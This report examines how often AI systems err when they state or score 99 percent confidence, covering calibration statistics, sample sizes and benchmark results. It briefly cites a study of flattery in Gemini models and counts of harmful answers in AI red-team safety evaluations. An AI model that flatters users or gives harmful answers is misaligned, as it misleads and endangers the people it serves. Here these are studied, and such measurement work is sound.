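# Error rates among AI outputs given with 99 percent confidence or more

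## What does a confidence of 99 percent claim, and where does the number come from?

Many AI systems attach a number, called the confidence, to each output, and people read it as the chance that the output is right. A common way to use it is to let the system act on its own when the confidence is above a chosen cut-off and send everything else to a person.

Microsoft Defender, a security product for company networks, can cut a laptop off from the network without asking anyone when its models classify the laptop as taken over by an attacker. Microsoft wrote in August 2026 that this happens only on a "high-confidence verdict", a threshold the company keeps at 99 percent precision. Precision here is the share of such actions that hit a real attack, so Microsoft accepts at most about one wrong isolation in a hundred in exchange for speed. At QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated the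 machine 128 seconds after the first alert.

Microsoft's documentation for Defender defines confidence as a detector's precision on real production data, so 99 percent means that 99 percent of the detector's alarms in that data were true. The measurement has a weakness, since Microsoft sorts true alarms from false ones partly with machine-learning outputs, but it is still based on counting errors. Most of the time, the 99 percent next to an AI output is a score for that single output, and it appears whether or not anyone has checked how often such outputs are right.

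In 2018, BuzzFeed News reported that Amazon had advised a 99 percent threshold for sensitive uses of its face recognition service, such as police work. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law told the outlet that people may wrongly take a 99 percent score to mean a 99 percent chance that the photo shows the matched person.

### Where the number comes from

Software can compute a confidence from a model (scored confidence), or the model can write one when a prompt asks for it (stated confidence). In this report, an output is near-certain if it has either kind of confidence at 99 percent or more. The several forms of scored confidence measure quite different things.

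The oldest form of confidence score is the class probability. A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as "malicious" or "harmless". It produces a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The largest result is the class probability. With two labels, it is 0.99 when the logits are about 4.6 apart. Doubling every logit would leave all the answers the same but raise 0.99 to 0.9999. The class probability depends on the scale of the logits, which the formula does not tie to how often the classifier is right.

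Training tends to push a network's confidence up, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The usual training objective rewards a network for assigning high probability to the correct label. Even after the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can score better on the objective by raising those probabilities further, and a large network has the capacity to do so. Their 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence matched its accuracy. They did not claim to have proved the cause, and these networks are a decade old, though the same objective is still in common use.

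Language models also have a softmax. They write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. This token probability measures how likely the model is to write that token after the preceding text, not how likely the resulting answer is to be correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that a wrong answer can have a high probability once the model has written faulty reasoning, because the answer follows from that reasoning.

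Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. If a model had already written that the answer should be C, the probability of the letter C in the answer field was biased. Long answers have the opposite problem: fifty tokens at 0.99 each have a joint probability of 0.99 to the fiftieth power, about 0.61. Anyone who calculates confidence from token probabilities has to choose which tokens to count and how to combine them, and that choice alone can determine whether an output passes a 99 percent threshold.

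Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and count how often the most common answer comes up. Fifty identical answers out of fifty is 100 percent agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family with a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four options. Each entry in the data was one tester's 50 samples on one question. The full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of about 450 entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those high-agreement entries. Because they include agreement as low as 80 percent, this figure does not estimate the error rate at 99 percent, but it is still a very poor result for a measure that many pipelines use as confidence.

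Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answer varies, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all carry the same meaning. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

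Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed tendency to choose particular wrong options on each question. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data on the science questions, such a tendency reproduces 81 to 93 percent of that agreement, so taking more samples would mostly measure the same tendency again.

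Stated confidence is popular because it requires no access to the model's internals. Michael and colleagues asked models for a number from 0.0 to 1.0 that honestly reflected the chance of being correct. A model generates this number the same way it generates any other text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with such prompts in *Confidence Bench*, and caution that the reported probabilities may partly reflect the prompt's framing or the models' tendency to follow instructions.

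The confidence figures are also coarse. On questions about life expectancy, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model that uses only multiples of 5 can't give a figure between 95 and 100 percent, so it never reports 99.

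A model that states higher confidence than another is also not necessarily more accurate. Two models from 2025 were tested on 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.35 percent and was right 84.9 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 stated an average of 82.6 percent and was right 86.1 percent of the time.

### Calibration

Any of these numbers can become a usable probability, but only through a comparison with outcomes. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct outputs at that confidence. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as

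P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

About 80 of every 100 outputs given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. If confidence matches accuracy this way at higher levels too, outputs at exactly 0.99 are wrong 1 percent of the time, those at 0.999 are wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and the whole group at or above 0.99 is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. Almost every rule that uses a 99 percent cut-off assumes this. Testing the assumption near 99 percent requires checking a great many outputs against the truth.

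A calibrated score can also be useless for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated.

### Thresholds, and two error rates that people confuse

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough and passing the other cases to a person or another system. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a model that predicts, a function that scores each prediction, and a threshold. The threshold is the confidence above which the system acts on an output without further checking. Coverage is the share of all cases that exceed it. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) points out that rejecting more cases can lower the error rate among the accepted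 ones but also lowers coverage.

The design has an awkward side effect. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a review service for Amazon's image recognition in which a customer can set a confidence threshold, and only predictions below it go to human reviewers. Under that setting no reviewer sees a confident mistake. (The customer can choose a random sample instead.)

For anyone who relies on an accepted output, the number that matters is the error rate above the threshold:

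P(wrong | confidence ≥ 0.99) = wrong outputs above the threshold ÷ all outputs above the threshold.

A different number often appears in its place, the share of all cases that are both confident and wrong:

P(wrong and confidence ≥ 0.99) = wrong outputs above the threshold ÷ all cases.

The share of all documents that are confident errors equals the error rate above the threshold multiplied by coverage, which is the share of documents that pass the threshold. Low coverage can therefore make the share of confident errors small even when the error rate above the threshold is high. Suppose a filter processes 10,000 documents, 200 of them pass the 0.99 threshold, and 20 of those 200 are wrong. The error rate above the threshold is 10 percent, ten times the 1 percent that the threshold seems to imply, but only 0.2 percent of all documents are confident errors. Now suppose a second filter passes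 9,000 of the 10,000 documents and gets 90 of those wrong. Its error rate above the threshold is only 1 percent, but 0.9 percent of all documents are confident errors, more than four times the first filter's share.

The same reversal appears in real data. The table uses Ding's results on the science questions, with a threshold of at least 80 percent agreement. The last column is the product of the other two.

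| Model | Coverage | Error rate above the threshold | Confident and wrong, share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 59% | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 37% |

Among answers above the threshold, the smallest model has a slightly higher error rate than the others. But the largest model has by far the most of these errors as a share of all entries, because many more of its answers are above the threshold.

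Traub and colleagues see a use for both rates. The first, which they call selective risk, is the one that matters to a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. They prefer the second, generalized risk, for comparing methods across many thresholds, because it also counts the cases the system rejects. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) later adopted generalized risk to score models, calling it accepted-error mass. That choice is sensible for its purpose, but a reader who finds a small "confident error" figure in a paper should check the denominator before trusting a single accepted output.

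### How a good average hides a bad top band

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort outputs into bands of confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of outputs in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

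A model with a low ECE, such as 2 percentage points, can still have a much higher error rate at 99 percent confidence than that confidence implies. Suppose the model is overconfident by 2 points in every band. Outputs at 70 percent are then right 68 percent of the time, so errors rise from 30 to 32 in a hundred, a small relative increase. Outputs at 99 percent are right 97 percent of the time, so errors rise from 1 to 3 in a hundred, three times the rate that 99 percent confidence implies.

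Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) argue in *Beyond ECE* that a gap between confidence and accuracy should be measured relative to 1 − *c*, the error rate that a confidence of *c* implies. Their measure gives each error a weight of 1/(1 − *c*) and divides the sum of the weights by the number of outputs. An error at 0.70 has a weight of about 3.3, and one at 0.99 has a weight of 100. A calibrated model scores near 1, and a group of outputs at 0.99 with 3 percent wrong scores 3. They also prove that for any data set with at least one error, confidences can be assigned so that the expected calibration error (ECE) is less than 1 divided by the number of outputs while their measure is arbitrarily large.

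Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each confidence band by its share of outputs, so a large error in a small top band barely raises the total. If 5 percent of outputs carry 99 percent confidence and 30 percent of those are wrong, the 29-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds only about 1.5 points (0.05 × 29) to the ECE. If every other band were perfectly calibrated, the model would still look well calibrated overall.

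The choice of confidence bands can completely hide overconfidence among near-certain outputs. *Confidence Bench* uses ten equal bands, a common choice, and warns that results are sensitive to how the bands are chosen. The highest band runs from 90 to 100 percent. Suppose half the outputs in it have 92 percent confidence and are right 95 percent of the time, while the other half have 99 percent confidence and are right 96 percent of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95.5 percent, so the band shows no gap, even though the near-certain outputs are wrong four times as often as their confidence implies. Michael and colleagues put answers given with exactly 100 percent confidence in a separate band, which helps for those answers but still groups 99 percent with 91 percent.

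*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when most answers are right, a model with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that gives every answer 99 percent confidence and is right 97 percent of the time has an ECE of 2 points, but a 99 percent threshold would filter out none of its wrong answers.

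Checking each confidence band separately can make a model look more or less reliable than an average over the bands does. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports results by band for a task in which models fill in missing parts of proofs. Almost all the models did worst in the two bands with the highest stated confidence. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap between stated confidence and accuracy of only 0.8 points in its top band and 50 points in its worst. An average over the bands would make GPT-5.2 look less trustworthy near certainty than it was on this task.

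Even an error rate measured directly on outputs with 99 percent confidence or more holds only for cases like those tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a model or set its confidence threshold and the data the model receives in use. Calibration and the error rate above the threshold are averages over a particular mix of cases, so both can change when the mix changes, though the model and threshold stay the same.

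## How many checked cases does it take to establish an error rate below 1 percent?

Checking 100 outputs above the confidence threshold and finding no mistakes does not show that the error rate is below 1 percent. A system that errs 2 percent of the time would also make no mistakes in about 13 of every 100 such checks. Detecting errors this rare reliably takes a larger sample.

Suppose the true error rate is 1 percent. Each output drawn at random is then right with probability 0.99, and *n* independent outputs are all right with probability 0.99^n. By convention, statisticians want that probability at 5 percent or less before they treat a clean sample as evidence of a lower rate:

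0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If 299 randomly drawn outputs contain no errors, the error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same figure for harmful answers in safety tests, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 percent. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives nearly the same limits (3 ÷ 300 is 1 percent, and 3 ÷ 3,000 is 0.1 percent). The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to establish a rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

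The 95 percent confidence level means that a system with an error rate of 1 percent or more would produce a sample of this size with no errors at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this particular system errs less than 1 percent of the time. That chance also depends on how plausible each error rate was before the check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) treats all rates as equally likely beforehand and arrives at 298 cases, because that assumption has the same effect as one extra correct output.

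Even specialists swap the percentages for reliability and confidence. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army handbook, states that 29 tests without a failure, or 46 with one, show 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. Those results actually show 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, as *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) states. Showing 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence takes 45 tests without a failure.

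### Samples that contain errors

If one output turns out wrong, 299 checks are no longer enough. The calculation now adds the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method extends the sum to any number of errors. The last column of the table gives the chance that a system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass each test.

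| Errors allowed | Outputs to check | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

A system with a 0.5 percent error rate, half the limit, therefore fails the zero-error test more than three times in four. Longer tests that allow a few errors are fairer, but the team has to choose its test before it starts. If it checks 299 outputs, finds one error and then extends the sample to 473, the probability that a system with a 1 percent error rate passes rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

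When errors are more common, an interval for the rate is more useful than a pass or a fail. Take 6 errors in 20 outputs, an observed rate of 30 percent. Wilson's method gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of outputs and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is about 15 to 52 percent. Twenty outputs are enough here to rule out a 1 percent error rate, but they can't tell a system that fails one time in six from one that fails every other time.

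The exact method gives 12 to 54 percent for the same data, and the textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives 10 to 50 percent. The choice of method matters more when errors are rare. With no errors in the sample, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, whether the team checked 20 outputs or 2,000. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed one, fails in the same way because it can't draw an error from a sample that has none. Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

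The number of cases required also depends on whether the interval has one side or two. The 299 figure comes from a one-sided bound, which only limits how high the error rate could be. A two-sided exact interval splits its 5 percent between the two ends, so its upper limit is 1.2 percent after 299 checks with no errors. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes 368 error-free checks.

All of these methods assume that the team chose the threshold before it drew the sample. Brom examined models that pick one of several options and report a probability for it. When Brom took the lowest threshold at which accuracy in a labelled sample reached the target, the target accuracy failed to hold in 147 of 190 evaluations. A threshold that barely reaches the target in one sample often does so by luck. When Brom used a method that required a confidence bound to clear the target, the target accuracy held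 in all 190.

### Repeated answers are not separate cases

Asking one question 299 times mostly measures how the model handles that question. The answers may all be right because the question is easy, or all wrong because the model repeats the same error. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation among answers to the same question. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent cases. Sixty questions with five answers each produce 300 answers, but with a correlation of 0.5 these are equivalent to only about 100 independent cases. If none of the answers is wrong, the test establishes an error rate below 3 percent.

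The loss of effective sample size can be larger in real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but it made the 8,830 responses equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The study's published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

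Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

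Light rewording may not help much. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) took yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered with at least 80 percent stated confidence and fed them to three other models with small disturbances. Okutomi found no clear difference in how far these models' internal states moved between the questions GPT-4.1 mini had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly. The evidence is indirect because the internal states came from different models than the one that gave the answers, but it is consistent with errors that persist when the input changes slightly.

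The easiest remedy is to take one answer from each of 299 different cases. A team that needs several answers per question should resample whole questions when it calculates the interval, as the software described in *evalci* (2026) does.

### What a 90–100 band reveals about 99 percent

Published results often give a single error rate for all outputs with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Suppose this band holds 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong and 400 have a confidence of 99 percent or more. Those 400 could include all 50 errors or none, so their error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12.5 percent. In general, if a share *e* of the band is wrong and a share *s* has a confidence of 99 percent or more, the error rate among the outputs in *s* is at most e ÷ s and at least (e − (1 − s)) ÷ s, or zero if that is negative.

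A high error rate across a confidence band can therefore still put a lower limit on the error rate of its near-certain outputs. If 30 percent of the band's outputs are wrong and 80 percent are near-certain, at least 12.5 percent of the near-certain ones are wrong. Without the near-certain share, *s*, a reader has to assume that accuracy rises with confidence, which makes the band's error rate an upper limit for the outputs at 99 percent. That assumption is often reasonable, but nobody can check it from a single error rate for the whole band.

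Rounding creates a similar difficulty for the highest probabilities. Jev, one of the models Brom tested, returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers give one option exactly 1.00. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these were 0.996 before rounding and which were 0.99999.

### Faulty answer keys set a floor

Checkers usually compare an output with an answer key or a label that a person assigned. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to err 1 percent of the time. It would also fail the zero-error test about 95 percent of the time, because that is how often a sample of 299 labels would include at least one wrong label.

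Most audits of test sets find errors in more than 1 percent of questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3 percent on average across ten older test sets and 6.49 percent for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Its own audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3 percent, and the rate in individual sets ran from 0.6 to 18.2 percent. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports errors in 221 of 4,308 English answer keys, or 5.1 percent. That average is a poor guide to any one benchmark, since the rate was 13.4 percent for Web Questions, where answers can go out of date, and 0.1 percent for a set of reasoning problems.

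Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared 114 models to look for faulty answer keys in seven benchmarks. Stronger models agree with the key more often when a question is sound, so Land and Bikel flagged the questions on which stronger models agreed less often. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent had a wrong key or no single best answer. So did 3 percent of the unflagged questions, which is three times the error rate that a 99 percent claim allows. These verdicts are also uncertain, because a language model, GPT-5.4, made them from the judgments of several others. Many of the errors came from older benchmarks that the newer ones had copied, so two test sets can share the same wrong answer.

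The most thorough recent audit is of RVL-CDIP, the standard test for software that sorts scanned pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages over about two years, using written criteria that the original release lacked. The project lead reviewed every label the volunteers rejected or doubted and a sample of those they accepted. About 10.5 percent of the labels were faulty: 5.2 percent of pages fitted no category, 3.8 percent belonged in a different one, and 1.5 percent fitted more than one. The rate ranged from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31.3 percent for letters, although the letter figure depends heavily on how the criteria distinguish letters from memos.

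The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8 percent. A model whose output differs from only 1.2 percent of the labels must have reproduced most of the faulty ones. The test set includes 54 pages that contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most such pages in the collection are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 pages as advertisements.

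Models can also learn label errors and repeat them with high confidence. Confident learning, a common automatic method, estimates label errors from the probabilities a trained model gives to each label. In the test set, where human review found 11.8 percent of labels wrong or doubtful, the method's estimates ranged from 2.0 to 6.0 percent across eleven models. The most accurate model gave the lowest estimate and found only 10.5 percent of the bad labels. Label errors can therefore raise the measured error rate of a model that answers correctly, or lower that of a model that has learned the same errors.

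A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. An earlier sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP pages gave a share of faulty labels 0.7 percentage points lower than the later full review found in the same part of the collection, and sampling error explains only about 0.4 points of that difference. Larson and Leach suspect that people who review a whole category notice more borderline pages.

### Graders add errors and miss errors

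Many evaluations use software to decide whether an answer is right, often another language model. If the true error rate is *e*, the grader catches a share *c* of the errors, and it wrongly fails a share *f* of the correct outputs, the measured rate is

e × c + (1 − e) × f.

If the true error rate is 1 percent, a grader that catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly fails 2 percent of correct outputs will report a rate of 2.9 percent. More than two thirds of the errors it reports will be false. When almost every output is correct, wrongly failing even a small share of the correct ones can produce more false errors than real ones.

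Errors that a grader misses make the error rate look lower than it is. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which audits image benchmarks, model judges overlooked about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. If a grader misses a third of all errors, it would have to check 448 cases and find no errors, rather than 299, to establish that the true rate is below 1 percent.

Using several graders reveals disagreements about which cases are errors but doesn't resolve them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of human preference labels for pairs of chatbot answers. One model confirmed 191 labels as wrong. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of those, and all three agreed on only 38.

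High agreement with people doesn't show that a grader can catch rare errors, because when 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a grader that passes everything still agrees with people 99 percent of the time. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample, then adjusting the grader's overall result by the average difference between their scores and the grader's on that sample. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a sample of 25 human labels, the number in one of Arawjo's examples, would contain no errors 78 percent of the time.

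### A procedure for checking

1. Fix the threshold, the sample size and the number of errors allowed. Then draw different cases at random from the outputs above the threshold, with one output per case.
2. Have people establish the right answer without seeing the system's output or its confidence, and only then compare the two.
3. Recheck every apparent error against the original evidence. In *From Small to Large* (2026), eight or more of twelve models agreed on the same "wrong" answer to 94 medical questions, and a model-based audit faulted the answer key in 59 of them. When a recheck turns up a valid alternative answer, accept it for every system, as *The Shared Word* (2026) did with Dutch word puzzles. Recheck some of the apparent successes too, since a review of errors alone can only lower the measured rate.
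4. Report the number checked, the number wrong, any cases that stayed unclear, and the interval with its method. "No errors in 299 outputs, so below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, one-sided exact bound" is enough.

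## How often are language models wrong when they say they are nearly certain?

In tests since 2025, when language models stated a confidence of 90 percent or more, their error rate was usually between 5 and 30 percent. Error rates for 99 percent and above are much harder to find, but a few published averages are so close to 100 percent that simple arithmetic gives a usable range.

Michael and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right.

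That 9-point gap combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, average confidence was 84 percent and accuracy was 59 percent. On multiple-choice science trivia, confidence was 91 percent and accuracy was 96 percent. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in people in 1977.

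To isolate the effect of difficulty, the Berkeley team asked each model to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average, while the true chance was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the true chance was 92.0 percent. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true chance did. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48.

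The hard-easy effect matters when setting a confidence threshold. If a model's confidence barely drops as questions get harder, its answers at 99 percent confidence will include more errors on a hard task than on an easy one.

### What the averages imply near 100 percent

Michael and colleagues show the accuracy of answers stated at exactly 100 percent only as points on a graph, but their averages can be used to calculate a minimum error rate for answers at 90 percent confidence or more. On the true-or-false trivia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.35 percent, so at most 6.5 percent of its answers had a confidence below 90 percent, since a larger share would have pulled the average down. The model was wrong on 15.1 percent of all the questions. Even if every answer below 90 percent confidence was wrong, at least 9 percent of the answers at 90 percent or more were wrong too.

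The model must have stated exactly 100 percent confidence for at least about 60 percent of those answers. About 74 percent of its confidence figures on this test were multiples of 5, and given their average, at most 13 percent of all its figures could have been 95 or lower.

Faulty or ambiguous trivia questions may account for some of the errors. Eight of the 11 models, from four companies, scored between 82.9 and 86.1 percent on the trivia, and such questions would produce a cluster that tight. The logic puzzles are a cleaner test, though a small one. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence averaged 99.72 percent on 86 puzzles, which implies an error rate of about 0.3 percent. It got four wrong, an error rate of 4.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 11 percent.

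Models can also be too sure of answers that someone else wrote. In another of the Berkeley tests, each model received 1,790 question-and-answer pairs, was told that the answers were its own, and had to state the chance that each was right. Of the answers, 52.1 percent were right. The average stated chance was 95.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.8 percent for OpenAI's o3.

### Answers from a folder of documents

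Newer models have the same problem on office work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) built a synthetic folder of finance and insurance documents and wrote 41 questions about it. To decide whether a fund may buy more of an asset, for example, a model might have to find the investment rules in force on the day of a meeting, the clause limiting large holdings, and the fund's current value, each in a different file.

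Six models answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder (the clean condition) and three times with everything in it (the buried condition). They could search and read files with ordinary command-line tools and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table covers only answers with a confidence of 90 or more.

| Model | Clean: answers | Mean confidence | Wrong | Buried: answers | Mean confidence | Wrong |
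|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5 | 17.1% | 118 | 98.4 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 | 99.9 | 14.8% | 103 | 99.0 | 20.4% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6 | 14.4% | 101 | 97.4 | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8 | 7.1% | 85 | 93.1 | 8.2% |
| Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5 | 5.2% | 81 | 93.5 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4 | 4.8% | 76 | 94.0 | 6.6% |

The three models with the highest stated confidence have the highest error rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its clean answers in the top band, with a mean confidence of 98.5 percent, and was right on 82.9 percent of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 put 97 answers in that band, with a mean confidence of 94.5 percent, and was right on 94.8 percent, so its confidence closely matched its accuracy. When the evidence was buried, Fable 5's accuracy in the band fell to 88.9 percent, while its mean confidence fell by only one point.

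Gemini 3.1 Pro's results come closest to a direct measurement of the error rate at 99 percent confidence. Its 122 clean answers had a mean confidence of 99.9 percent, and 18 of them were wrong. If the model gave its confidence in whole numbers, at most nine answers were at 98 percent or lower, so at least 113 were at 99 or 100. The error rate at 99 percent or more was then between 8 and 16 percent, depending on how many of the wrong answers had lower confidence. That is at least eight times the 1 percent error rate expected at 99 percent confidence.

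Sánchez also ran a chart-reading quiz of 102 items. GPT-5.6-sol's mean stated confidence on the quiz was 97.9, and it answered 97.1 percent of the items correctly. Its stated confidence was nearly the same on the document questions, but it was wrong about six times as often. Testing the model only on charts would have made its confidence seem trustworthy.

One of two large uncertainties in the document figures is the small number of questions, only 41, each run three times. If the three runs always agreed, GPT-5.6-sol's 17.1 percent would be based on 41 independent cases, with an interval of about 9 to 31 percent. That interval still excludes 1 percent, but it is too wide to distinguish most of these models from one another, and Sánchez declines to rank them.

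The grader, a program that looked for the expected answer inside the model's answer, rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez ran a more tolerant version, which accepted 46 of the 282 answers that the original had marked wrong, or about one in six. If these corrections were spread evenly, GPT-5.6-sol's clean error rate would drop from 17 to about 14 percent. The tolerant version could also accept some wrong answers.

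Sánchez then checked a sample of 84 answers without seeing which model had written each one or what grade it had received. An automated second review had overturned a failing grade for 34 of these answers, and Sánchez agreed with 30 of those reversals. Sánchez also found two questions that contradicted their own source documents and a third whose answer key required a detail that the question didn't call for. Only three of the six models included that detail, so the faulty key produced a spurious difference between models.

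High confidence among the wrong answers survives every regrading, though its extent doesn't. In the buried condition, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a number had a confidence of 80 or more, and only 15 were below 50. Under the most thorough regrading, the share at 80 or more falls from 72 percent to about half. (This is the share of errors that were confident, not the share of confident answers that were errors.)

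### Forecasts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models from 2025 on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of error rates for forecasts with more than about 90 percent confidence. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the error rate is 27.7 percent in one table and 66.3 percent in another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the two figures are 14.7 and 69.2 percent.

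The wording of the prompt probably explains the conflict. The model had to answer "yes" or "no", then give its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 95 percent sure of "no" should have written 5. GPT-5.2 wrote a number below 50 for only one of the 300 questions. If the other 299 numbers were all predictions of "yes", it would have been right about 40 percent of the time, because only 40 percent of the questions ended in "yes". It was actually right 65.3 percent of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and written a high number next to it.

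This is an inference from the totals, but a fairly strong one. If GPT-5.2 was reporting confidence in its own answer, the 66.3 percent error rate includes many correct "no" forecasts, and 27.7 percent is the better estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale as intended, with 177 forecasts below 50. Its two error rates, 20.8 and 30 percent, are closer together, though the second comes from a band of only 20 forecasts. Across the five models, the more plausible error rates range from 14.7 to 32.4 percent, while good calibration would give less than 10 percent.

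Models also overestimate what they will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The mean forecast was 61.7 percent, but the model solved nine, or 10.3 percent.

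Only one of those forecasts reached 90 percent, and the model failed to solve that problem. The probabilities were far too high, but they were still useful for choosing which problems to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

### Ranges meant to hold the truth 99 times in 100

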